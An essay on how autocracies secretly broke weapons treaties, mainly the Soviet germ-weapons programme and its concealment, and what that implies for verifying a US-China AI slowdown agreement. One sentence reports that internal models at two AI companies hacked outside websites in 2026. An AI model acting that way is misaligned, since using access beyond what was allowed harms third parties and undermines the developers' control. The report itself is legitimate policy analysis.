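# Secret violation of weapons agreements by autocracies and lessons for AI restraint

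## Why does it matter whether autocracies keep weapons agreements?

An arms control agreement is a promise between states to limit a kind of weapon, reduce their stocks of it or give it up. The parties are often rivals, and each accepts a restriction because it expects the others to accept the same one. A state that keeps the promise while its rival secretly keeps building the weapon may end up worse off than if nobody had signed. Many agreements therefore provide for verification, which means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is complying. That evidence comes from inspectors, satellites, exchanged records and intelligence services that look for hidden activity.

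An autocracy is a state whose ruler or ruling party cannot lose power in a free election and faces no check from independent courts, parliament or press. Decisive power may lie with a party, an officer corps or, under personalist rule, one person. Autocracies have signed most of the large weapons treaties, and some have committed secret violations, meaning that they did what an agreement forbids while remaining a party to it and denying the breach. The largest known case is the Soviet germ-weapons programme, which ran for the whole period in which a treaty bound the USSR to have no such weapons. Much of the programme operated inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation.

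That history is newly relevant in 2026 because researchers, AI companies and some politicians are asking whether the United States could agree with China, a one-party autocracy, to slow AI development.

### What the main treaties forbid and who checks

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, bans developing, making and keeping biological weapons. It has no inspection system. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five security agreements to draw lessons for AI, describes the treaty as relying on its members' commitments, information they volunteer and consultation when one member suspects another of breaking it.

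The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and forbids every other member from making or acquiring nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the nuclear facilities of those other members. The agency cannot punish a breach itself, so its board can only refer it to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions.

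The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) came into force in 1997. Its 193 members may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, a standing body in The Hague, monitors the destruction, inspects members routinely and can investigate accusations on site.

These differences affect what we can conclude from past violations. The Soviet programme broke a treaty that had no inspectors, so it is weak evidence of what the same government would have done under inspection, but it does show how long a breach can last without it. The detection lag is the time between the start of a secret violation and the moment other states have convincing evidence of it. Wasil and colleagues note that it took defectors, insiders who escaped to another state, to expose the Soviet programme. States have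 also violated treaties that do have inspectors. The same study lists Iran's secret nuclear programme and Syria's use of chemical weapons among the examples.

### What an AI slowdown agreement would restrict

Under an AI slowdown agreement, states would limit or delay the development of more capable AI systems. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, August 2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, lists fairly concrete restrictions. The main target is autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their own successors with little human direction. Governments could cap the time that AI agents work unattended, monitor how much compute (specialised chips and the calculations done on them) a company uses to run models for its own purposes, and forbid AI systems from starting training runs themselves. They could also limit post-training, in which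 developers take a model already trained on a large body of data and improve it at tasks such as coding. Training for safety, or for narrow uses in medicine, could continue.

An AI agreement would mostly govern the daily work of engineers inside companies, whereas a missile treaty mainly governs what a government's own armed forces hold. Each government would have to make commercial firms stop doing something profitable, which is why a ruler's power over his own side comes up so early in the discussion.

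The discussion focuses on the United States and China because they lead in AI and neither wants to slow down alone. Pressure for a joint arrangement grew during the summer of 2026. Choussat and Khoja report that on 28 July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development, and that the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. Both companies disclosed that month that their internal models had hacked outside websites. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, they paused training, largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards, and then called for coordinated pacing, with Anthropic asking for a "lawful, verifiable, effective" mechanism.

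Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* cites the Cold War as a precedent for talking to an adversary about such things. Washington and Moscow found common ground on avoiding accidental nuclear war and limiting chemical and biological weapons because each thought certain outcomes would be disastrous for itself. This helps explain why rivals sign agreements, but it is weaker evidence that they will comply, since the Soviet Union cheated most on biological weapons.

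### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

No AI slowdown agreement exists, and neither the United States nor China has announced negotiations on one. After a summit in Washington in late September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI) and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using the channel. The Chinese foreign ministry described the same two results in similar words, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, and both sides expected the next round in November. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year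 and perhaps a year and a half, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The November meeting took place in Shenzhen, on the margins of an Asia-Pacific summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said on 10 November that the agenda would cover how to evaluate advanced models before release, how to preserve human control, and the incident channel. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) observed that he did not say whether the channel was working yet. Two announcements followed, both from the American side. On 20 November, Bessent said Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contained this, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump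 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how it would work. The same day, Trump told the press he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

China's own account gave less detail. Its foreign ministry spoke of preventing AI risks and keeping the technology under human control but named no limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz. Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in November 2024, according to the same article. Press coverage leaves it unclear whether the dialogue itself held a formal session in Shenzhen. The rivalry continued, and a new US rule restricting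 China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

Neither side has yet made a promise it could break. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times before the meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Even the modest incident channel would depend on what each government can get its own companies to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need domestic rules requiring large AI firms to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other.

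### Two opposed claims about a ruler's power

An autocrat usually has more enforcement power than an elected leader, meaning he is better able to make his own agencies, soldiers, scientists and firms obey a restriction. People draw opposite conclusions from this.

Some see an autocrat as a better partner because he faces fewer obstacles at home. An American president who signed a slowdown would have to carry it past Congress, the courts, companies with money and lawyers, and the next election. These obstacles are already visible. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* describes American technology magnates who do not want to be governed, and a president who won their support by promising them free rein. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development, while Trump opposes "any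 form of globalist regulation", as VOA reports. The administration has an accord with leading AI companies, but its language is soft. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies "will aim to" have board committees review their compliance by the end of January 2027. A later president can also withdraw from an agreement, as happened in 2018 when the United States left the nuclear deal it had joined with Iran in 2015. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran at first kept complying after the withdrawal, as IAEA reports confirmed.

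On this view, if a ruler who commands every laboratory orders them to stop, no judge will let them continue and no opposition party will campaign to lift the ban. Other states therefore need to persuade only one man or a small committee.

The opposing claim is that the absence of these same obstacles makes it easier for an autocracy to break an agreement. Reporters, judges, opposition legislators and discontented employees can slow a democratic government down whether it wants to keep an agreement or break one. A secret American breach of an AI deal would have to escape the notice of newspapers, congressional committees that control funding, company auditors, and any engineer unhappy enough to talk. Their scrutiny helps foreign governments verify American compliance. In an autocracy the ruler can silence most of these people. An engineer who knows about a forbidden project has no newspaper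 to call and risks prison if he tries, so foreign governments must rely on what they can see from outside until somebody defects, and violations take longer to detect. For AI even a short delay could be damaging. If Trump is right that the American lead is a year to eighteen months, a violation that stayed hidden for that long while American companies stood still could eliminate it.

The second claim has a further step, and it seems to me the harder one to answer.

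 A ruler with enough power to close every laboratory also has enough to keep one open, and to make its staff lie to inspectors.

### The dispute in 2026

Both positions have recent defenders, although neither side puts its case in quite these terms. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China favours international controls on AI because Beijing "intends to cheat". The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, published the essay in July. Dodge and Hochberg expect American companies to mostly comply with a treaty because US law would back it, but they think the Chinese Communist Party, which is above the law in China, would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also argue that China wants controls because it is behind and could catch up if a slowdown bound only its rival. They cite Germany's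 evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control as precedents, and they want Washington to deny China chips and know-how instead of negotiating.

The contrast between the two legal systems is the best part of this argument because it shows that the Party could cheat without its own courts stopping it. Dodge and Hochberg offer no order, document or official's statement showing that it plans to, only China's record under trade agreements and the two historical parallels. The German parallel fits badly. By their own account, the other powers knew about the violations but lacked the will to respond, so the failure was in punishment rather than detection. Germany also began its secret rearmament in the 1920s under the Weimar Republic, an elected government.

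The essay also calls verification of AI almost impossible, because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could count. (A footnote discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this passage, and that the authors edited it.) That flexibility is a serious problem for a treaty on how people use AI, but less of one for a slowdown, which would restrict the training of new models and the research behind them.

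Choussat and Khoja maintain that a deal would not require goodwill or trust. Unemployment, terrorism and runaway AI agents would hurt both countries whichever of them built the system responsible, so each has its own reasons to make sure the other is not being reckless. Those reasons do not give either government a motive to restrain itself, however, since it could consistently want its rival's laboratories shut and its own running. Their case therefore depends mainly on catching violations, through inspectors whom each country would place inside the other's AI companies, and on the threat of export controls or sabotage against a country that refused.

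Their precedent is the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's nuclear warheads for more than two decades. It is a good precedent for adversaries accepting intrusive checks, but Russia halted those inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty six months later, as Wasil and colleagues relate. An agreement can work without trust in a ruler's word, but it still depends on his willingness to keep letting foreign inspectors in.

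Neither side in this exchange counts on Chinese good faith, but they disagree about whether outsiders could detect a violation in time to respond.

### The power to enforce and the will to comply

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from conflating whether a ruler can make others obey with whether he will keep the promise himself. If China signed a limit on AI training and a company in Shenzhen exceeded it without permission, that would be a failure of enforcement power. China would need stronger domestic control, of the kind Triolo thinks even an incident channel needs. If the leadership instead ordered a military laboratory to train the same model in secret, it would be using its enforcement power to break the agreement. Only foreign verification and a penalty the leadership feared could help in that case.

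If a technology firm broke an AI agreement, it might look the same from abroad whether the firm was defying its government or following secret orders, since a satellite would photograph the same data centre in both cases. A government with more power over its subordinates will face less defiance, but it can also carry out a secret violation more easily. Evidence that a government controls its technology firms therefore shows only that it could enforce a slowdown. Similarly, a long-hidden weapons programme is evidence that a state's leaders acted in bad faith, but usually also that the state can keep thousands of employees working and silent.

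A third possibility is that a ruler sincerely intends to comply, but his officers continue the weapons programme without telling him. The secrecy that hides a programme from foreigners can also hide it from the ruler who is supposed to control it.

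## How did the Soviet Union hide its germ-weapons programme?

The Red Army began work on germ weapons in 1928, more than forty years before the Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972. For most of that time, the work broke no treaty, because international law banned the use of such weapons but not their possession. The programme began to grow quickly in the early 1970s, just as Moscow was accepting a ban, and it became illegal when the treaty came into force in 1975.

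Most of what outsiders know about the Soviet germ-weapons programme comes from people who worked in it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) reports that the Soviet records of the decision remain closed, and that the officers who ran the military side have spoken only to deny that the programme existed or that it was offensive. Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, a researcher at the University of Maryland, interviewed former Soviet scientists for their long 2012 history of the programme. Those scientists came from its civilian branch, and none had the clearance to know how the leadership made its decisions. The evidence is therefore much better on how the institutes kept their secret than on why the leadership wanted the weapons.

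### A treaty and a secret decree

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and over the next three years his government destroyed its stocks and began converting the facilities to other work. Britain, which had already abandoned its own programme, proposed a treaty to ban the weapons worldwide. Moscow opposed the idea at first but accepted it in 1971. Leitenberg (2014) says in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, his testimony to a US House committee, that American and Soviet negotiators settled the final wording between them and removed the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site verification. Both omissions later protected the Soviet programme, because a laboratory studying a dangerous microbe could claim a lawful reason for doing so and no foreigner had the right to inspect it.

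At the end of 1971, with the treaty nearly ready, the Communist Party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev secretly approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme. Zilinskas dates the decision only to between 1969 and 1971, but he also places the top-secret order in 1971. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in April 1972. According to Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, a 2025 comparison of the Soviet and Iraqi cases, a further decree founded Biopreparat in 1973. When Moscow ratified the treaty in February 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons, according to lecture slides from the University of Maryland. The treaty came into force that March, and the programme violated it from then on.

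Brezhnev's government had decided to expand the programme before it signed the treaty, so it made its promise in bad faith rather than abandoning it later under pressure.

### How large the programme became

The Ministry of Defence had its own germ-weapons institutes. It also paid for and supervised Biopreparat through a small department called the 15th Directorate. The ministries of agriculture and health ran other sites, and institutes of the Academy of Sciences contributed research.

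Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Smithson gives a similar number of sites and puts the workforce at about 65,000, with roughly 30,000 in Biopreparat, 15,000 under the 15th Directorate and 10,000 working on weapons against crops and livestock. Other counts are somewhat higher. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover, while the Maryland slides list five main sites and 40 lesser ones for Biopreparat alone. Much of the difference probably depends on whether a count includes plants that were kept ready for wartime production but made no weapons in peacetime.

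The staff figures need more caution than the number of sites, because Smithson takes them largely from a single source, Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988. He left for the United States in 1992 and told his story in *Biohazard* (1999), written with Handelman. His seniority makes him a good witness to the organisation's structure and habits of secrecy.

Other evidence contradicts Alibek's account of the weapons themselves. Smithson acknowledges that the CIA and the Pentagon concluded he had exaggerated the plants' annual output, although Western visitors later found the plants' capacity astonishing. Alibek also describes a meeting at army headquarters in 1988 about loading germ agents onto the SS-18, an intercontinental missile, and Smithson presents this as part of Soviet war plans. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever possessed a germ warhead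 for such a missile. According to the Maryland slides, the claim does not appear in the records of Alibek's debriefing, and an SS-18 project begun in the 1970s stalled and was never completed. The meeting may well have taken place, but the weapon did not exist. The bombs and spray tanks that did exist could have reached Europe and China, but no part of the United States except Alaska.

The programme kept growing into the 1980s. Zilinskas quotes the director of a participating Moscow institute, who named three government decrees behind the work, issued in 1973, 1981 and 1985. Gorbachev approved a five-year, billion-dollar plan for new agents and plants, according to Smithson, who again relies on Alibek. Seven or eight of the factories existed mainly to begin mass production if the leadership expected a major war. This also helped to hide the programme, because a factory could stand ready for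 years without containing any weapons. Leitenberg notes that as late as 1990 the stockpile contained only natural strains of the older kind, and nothing produced by the genetic engineering that had been the purpose of the expansion.

### How so many people kept the secret

The Soviet Union hid the programme partly behind real civilian work. Many Biopreparat sites made medicines and veterinary products, some of them for export. About 15 per cent of the work was civilian, according to the Maryland slides, so the institutes could truthfully tell people living nearby about that part. Soviet officials called such a cover story a "legend". It was easy to believe because the country already had a large industry that grew microbes for drugs and food supplements. A second government order, in 1974, also promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and manufacturing, which explained the new laboratories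 and the many biologists working in them.

The organisation also removed the outward signs of military control. Institutes used post office box numbers as addresses. Alibek was an army colonel, but he never wore his uniform to work, and he carried one identity document that showed his rank and another that described him as a civilian employee. Biopreparat's headquarters was in a mansion behind a wall on a narrow Moscow street. Officials called germ weapons "special problems" even in the papers of the Politburo, the small committee that ruled the country.

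Inside the institutes, managers controlled what each employee knew. Smithson describes four levels of clearance:

| Level | What the employee learned |
|---|---|
| First | The job was ordinary research on viruses or bacteria |
| Second | The research would serve only to defend against an aggressive American programme |
| Third | The work was offensive, with an outline of some projects |
| Fourth | Details of particular weapons projects and some of the links between them |

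Scientists signed a promise of secrecy at every step. The Maryland slides have three levels because they put everyone who knew the truth into a single group. According to the slides, 30 of the 4,200 employees at Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, held the highest clearance. If a foreign intelligence service had recruited one of the other 4,170, that person would probably have described the work as civilian or defensive, and might have believed it.

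Many employees were less deceived than this system implies. Newcomers found it odd that they could not discuss their work with scientists in the next laboratory, and they noticed the heavy security around nearby buildings. Igor Domaradski, a senior scientist in the programme, later said that only someone with a baby's innocence could have failed to see what the work was for. Smithson learned in her interviews that one scientist vomited within minutes of being told the truth by officials. The clearance levels probably did more to deny employees proof than to keep them ignorant, and they also helped anyone who preferred not to know.

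The claim that the work was defensive helped ease scientists' consciences as well as keep the programme secret. Officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, occasionally told staff in briefings that the Americans were building germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same, but they never produced any evidence. Scientists at the military institutes knew of the BWC and heard that the United States was breaking it. Those at Biopreparat have said that nobody told them about the treaty. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported in 1975 that the BWC had come into force, but scientists could not learn from the report that their work was illegal. It left out Articles I and II, which ban germ weapons and require countries to get rid of existing ones.

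Two KGB departments in every institute kept the records and controlled all communications. Many of the scientists lived in remote closed towns that did not appear on maps, and only a few of the most trusted could travel abroad. The scientists also had good pay, access to Communist Party shops and holidays in special resorts, so one who made trouble risked losing these privileges as well as his freedom.

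An employee who objected had nowhere to take the complaint. Censors read everything before publication or broadcast, and some of them worked inside the Academy of Sciences and the Ministry of Defence. The parliament approved whatever the party put before it. Smithson, drawing on Alibek, writes that the Ministry of Justice had special courts, judges and lawyers for legal matters involving the germ-weapons sites. She also writes that many scientists objected in private but felt they could not resign without extreme consequences.

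This strongly supports the claim that an autocracy can hide a violation more easily. The Soviet state hid its programme with the censorship, travel controls and secret police that it already applied to everyone, and it could have used the same tools to enforce the treaty on its own scientists.

The programme was also hidden from other parts of the Soviet government. Zilinskas reports that it was classified more highly than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal, and that even in the General Staff only a few people are likely to have known about it. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed former high-level Soviet planners about military strategy, and the two resulting volumes do not contain the word "biological". Some of the planners may have been hiding what they knew, but it is quite possible that others had never heard of the germ weapons, even though they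 planned for nuclear war.

### Why Moscow wanted the weapons

The military argument for germ weapons was that they would surprise an enemy. Around 1970 the General Staff believed that the United States was ahead in nuclear forces, and the Soviet Union also faced China, whose troops had clashed with Soviet forces on the border in 1969. Zilinskas argues that germ weapons seemed likely to correct the balance because nobody would know about them or have prepared against them. The American withdrawal made them more attractive, since the Soviet Union would now be the only great power with a serious programme. They were also cheap compared with other weapons, according to Biopreparat's director, Yuri Kalinin.

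This explains why generals might have accepted the weapons, but generals were not the main people pushing for them. One group in the defence ministry thought the older programme was ineffective, and unnecessary for a country with a growing nuclear arsenal. The Maryland slides describe the ministry as unenthusiastic about the expansion even after the leadership had approved it. Leitenberg still does not know how the armed forces meant to use the weapons, or against whom. Scientists who talked to him and Zilinskas often named China as the target, but they were repeating what they had heard from military colleagues.

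The programme's most energetic advocate was the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov. Soviet biology was decades behind the West because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and had it banned from teaching and research until 1964. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties, and was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo. In 1970 or 1971 he wrote to the Central Committee that the country needed modern biotechnology for weapons. Colleagues recalled him saying that he would get no support if he offered ten medicines, but all the support he wanted if he offered one weapon. Zilinskas cannot confirm the remark, but several former scientists told him and Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in germ weapons and promoted them to gain influence and funds.

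He needed an ally in the military and found one in General Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor who had run the older programme for years and had to defend it against sceptics. Together they offered the leadership new science and a military use for it. The Politburo was poorly placed to question them. Former Soviet planners recalled that Brezhnev disliked thinking about military matters and left them to his defence minister, and one said that politicians essentially did not oversee what the armed forces chose to build.

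Brezhnev could have refused, and no court or legislature would have overruled him. But no court or legislature could examine the proposal either, and he heard about the threat from the people who wanted the programme, so his power over his officials did not give him close control of this decision.

Zilinskas adds that the leadership went ahead partly because it expected to keep the programme secret, which would let Moscow enjoy the reputation of a state that kept the treaty while it prepared a surprise for its enemies. If he is right, the ability to hide a violation was one of its causes. This is an inference, since no Soviet paper from 1971 is available to confirm it, but it fits what happened fifteen years later. In November 1986 the Politburo began to discuss destroying its germ-weapons stocks. According to the Maryland slides, it did so because a chemical weapons treaty under negotiation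 might bring inspectors to Soviet sites. The leaders meant to keep the rest of the programme, but the prospect of foreign inspectors had an effect that the BWC, which had no inspectors, had not had in eleven years.

### Did American deception make matters worse?

Soviet officials often said that the United States had kept a secret programme of its own. According to the story that circulated, it had closed its military laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies. Some officials may have believed this. When the Soviet health minister visited the former American germ-weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that he had seen too little. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American threats, which helped the armed forces get money, and an official outside the intelligence services would have found its reports hard to dispute. Zilinskas thinks that the heads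 of the intelligence services must have known the story was false, because they saw the raw reports.

The United States had encouraged this belief. From about 1965, the FBI and the US Army used double agents to feed Soviet intelligence false information on chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they added the claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this early in 1971, and the operation had stopped by the middle of the year. It is unclear from the Maryland slides whether the agents ever sent Moscow a correction.

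Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, brought the affair to wider attention. In *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) he asked whether US intelligence had been "a little too clever". Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet intelligence officer working for the Americans, had passed on the false story. In Garthoff's account, the Soviet leadership stepped up its germ-weapons work in January 1973, at about the time it received the story. Leitenberg and Zilinskas took a cautious version of this view in their 2012 book, writing that the deception "may have led to" a great expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, as quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* makes the milder claim that the deception may have reinforced something Soviet leaders already believed.

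By 2014 Leitenberg rejected the idea, telling Congress that the deception had been foolish but had not affected the Soviet decision. He had found no mention of the deception in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, and his interviews with former Politburo staff, diplomats and programme managers led him to the same conclusion. He also pointed out that Soviet intelligence never found the supposed American programme in two decades.

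His evidence is not conclusive. The papers date from at least fourteen years after the decree, and officials in 1986 had little reason to record why their predecessors had acted. The interviews are stronger evidence, but he did not interview the people who made the decision in 1971. The timing does not settle the question either, because the false reports arrived before the decree and could have influenced it. Still, the programme was already four decades old, and Ovchinnikov had his own reasons for promoting it, so the deception is very unlikely to have been the main cause. At most, it gave Smirnov and Ovchinnikov a better argument. A government that doubts a rival's compliance needs little evidence to justify its own cheating, and the rival's false reports provided some.

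### What Western governments missed

In 1969 the CIA judged that Soviet commanders were sceptical of biological weapons because the effects were delayed and unpredictable and could harm their own population. It believed the Soviet Union had defences and some ability to retaliate, and expected political considerations to weigh heavily against first use. Smithson calls this estimate "far off the mark". That seems too harsh on one point, since she and Zilinskas both report that the Soviet military did have doubts at the time. The estimate went wrong mainly because Soviet policy changed two years later and Western analysts did not find out.

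Western governments had little evidence of the programme. A laboratory that makes vaccines and one that makes germ weapons use much the same equipment and look alike from the air. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in a passage that the Federation of American Scientists quotes, describe American intelligence on the subject in the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value", and as only slightly better in the 1980s. Western officials also paid little attention. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Davis (2014), a former British intelligence officer, calls their attitude between 1972 and 1989 "nuclear blindness". He writes that they could hardly imagine a threat to their security from anything except nuclear weapons, and thought that their own nuclear weapons were an answer to every other danger.

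### The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk

An accident nearly exposed the programme in April 1979. Maintenance staff at Compound 19, a military site in Sverdlovsk, failed to replace a filter on a vent, and anthrax spores drifted over the neighbourhood. At least 68 people died. The authorities gathered the patients in a military hospital, kept mourners away from the funerals and told local doctors that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak. The story was plausible because anthrax occurred naturally in the region.

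The first public report appeared that October in a Russian-language émigré newspaper in Frankfurt, with few details. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that collects declassified documents, has traced what followed. The CIA at first found too little evidence to blame a weapons site. As more accounts came from émigrés, analysts went back to satellite pictures and intercepted signals from the spring and found roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the Soviet defence minister. The Americans had held this evidence for months but had not understood it until people from the Soviet Union told them what to look for. By March 1980 the Pentagon's intelligence agency thought the evidence pointed strongly to an illegal store of germ agents.

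Moscow called the accusation a lie meant to speed up the arms race and refused to let foreign investigators into the city. According to the Maryland slides, the Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times. The Soviet foreign ministry replied that the Americans were harming the treaty or destroying détente, the easing of tensions between the two powers. The BWC gave nobody a right to inspect, so the dispute remained unresolved.

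Some Western scientists accepted the Soviet explanation. The best known was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons and whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence. He had reasons to doubt the American account. Deaths had continued for nearly two months, which seemed too long for inhaled anthrax, so American analysts supposed that the later victims had eaten infected meat. Meselson replied that nobody had shown any sign of intestinal anthrax, and he distrusted informants who mostly repeated what Soviet doctors had told them. An American professor who had lived in Sverdlovsk that spring had noticed nothing unusual. In April 1988 Soviet scientists presented the meat story, with autopsy data, at meetings in three American cities. Meselson called it "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax, and repeated this view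 at a Senate hearing in 1989.

Meselson changed his mind once he could visit. In 1992 and 1993 the new Russian government let his team into Sverdlovsk, where they saw preserved tissue showing that the victims had breathed in the spores. Older research, which investigators had overlooked, showed that inhaled anthrax could take weeks to cause symptoms, and a map of the victims matched the direction of the wind from Compound 19. Meselson published this conclusion in 1994, but he and American weapons experts still disagreed about how much had escaped. He estimated a gram at most, while they believed it was pounds. A gram could have come from defensive research, which the treaty allows. An inspector who found anthrax in a Soviet laboratory would also have had difficulty telling whether the work was illegal, because that depends on its purpose.

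Boris Yeltsin, later president of Russia, was party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979 and came to believe that the KGB and the army had lied to him about the cause of the anthrax outbreak. He said in 1992 that the head of the KGB had then asked the defence minister to scrap the production site, and that he had assumed this was done. Instead the army moved the work, and the National Security Archive reports that a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan took over the lost production. Yeltsin had his own reputation to protect when he told this story, but the move to Kazakhstan did take place.

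American officials made their claims easier to doubt. Early press reports put the death toll at a thousand or more, and an Air Force summary cited unofficial estimates of up to 2,000. The Reagan administration also linked the Sverdlovsk case to a second accusation, that Soviet allies in Southeast Asia were attacking people with a natural poison known as "yellow rain". The CIA endorsed that charge in 1982. Later investigations, some involving Meselson, found it unsubstantiated, and the Maryland slides state that the Soviet programme never produced such poisons. Scientists who had seen this accusation fail naturally doubted the Sverdlovsk one, which came from the same agencies. But the National Security Archive judges that the American charges about a Soviet programme understated it, though many thought them exaggerated at the time.

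### A defector and the length of the delay

Convincing evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. His institute was one of the four most important in Biopreparat's research network. (Zilinskas dates the defection to March 1989, but Davis, who helped to question Pasechnik, and Leitenberg both confirm October.) Pasechnik could explain what the civilian institutes were for and who gave them their orders, which satellites could not show. British and American officials debriefed him for several months before they confronted Moscow. Gorbachev continued to deny the programme, although papers published by the National Security Archive show that senior members of his government knew of the concealment. Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

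The detection lag was almost eighteen years from the decree at the end of 1971, or fourteen years and seven months from March 1975, when the treaty took effect and the programme became a violation. Counting the American assessment of Sverdlovsk as detection would shorten the lag from 1975 to five years, but that assessment concerned a single site, rested on circumstantial evidence, and failed to persuade some of the Western scientists best qualified to judge it. Pasechnik did not know everything, and the full scale of the programme became clear only after Alibek reached the United States in 1992, more than twenty years after the decree.

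## Could Soviet and Russian leaders stop the programme?

After Pasechnik's defection in October 1989, the leaders in Moscow had strong reasons to close the germ-weapons programme. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted trade and arms cuts from the Western governments that now knew about it. Boris Yeltsin, who led Russia after the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, promised those governments that he would end it. *The Soviet biological weapons program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) reports that Gorbachev tried to close the programme, but that the British and American governments never obtained clear evidence that he had succeeded. If enforcement power works as its proponents suppose, an order from the top should have been enough to close it.

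The evidence for these years is much better than for the 1970s because one official, Vitaly Katayev, kept his papers. He designed missiles before joining the staff of the Central Committee in 1974, and he worked on arms control there until the Soviet state collapsed. His notebooks and memos are now at Stanford University. *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* (Porfirenko 2007) lists among them notes of meetings in the office of Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman 2010), published by the National Security Archive, presents eight of the papers in English. The papers are strong evidence of who knew about the programme and when, but weaker evidence of motives. Alibek's memoir covers the same years from inside Biopreparat, but some of its claims about the leadership are not supported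 by documents.

### A slow start on the stockpile

The Politburo had decided to get rid of part of the programme before Pasechnik left. Its discussions from November 1986 led to a plan to destroy the stocks and the machines for filling weapons within about eighteen months. The defence ministry and Biopreparat then repeatedly asked for extensions, into 1990. Leitenberg finds that the destruction apparently did not start until late 1989, three years after the Politburo first discussed it.

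The plan did not cover research, so the delay shows how the military handled an order to give up weapons, but not how it would have handled an order to close the programme. Gorbachev may have been expanding the work at the same time, since Smithson dates his approval of the five-year plan to the winter of 1987. The two decisions are compatible, because factories on standby could replace a stockpile within months. But none of the eight published papers confirms Alibek's claim that Gorbachev approved the five-year plan.

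On 27 July 1989, Biopreparat's director, Yuri Kalinin, was still promoting germ weapons, telling a Politburo commission that they were the poor man's atom bomb. Katayev wrote down Kalinin's figures, and *The Dead Hand*, Hoffman's (2011) lecture on his book of the same name, presents them. Where conventional weapons cost 2,000 dollars, nuclear weapons cost 800, chemical weapons 60 and germ weapons one. Kalinin ran the organisation that would have had to close, and he was one of the few people who could tell the Politburo what it did.

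### The quarrel over Sverdlovsk

Soviet officials understood that Pasechnik could expose them, and they began to prepare for questions. According to an internal note of 19 December 1989, participants in a high-level discussion had decided to keep attributing the Sverdlovsk deaths to natural anthrax. The note's author nevertheless hinted that the military compound might have been involved.

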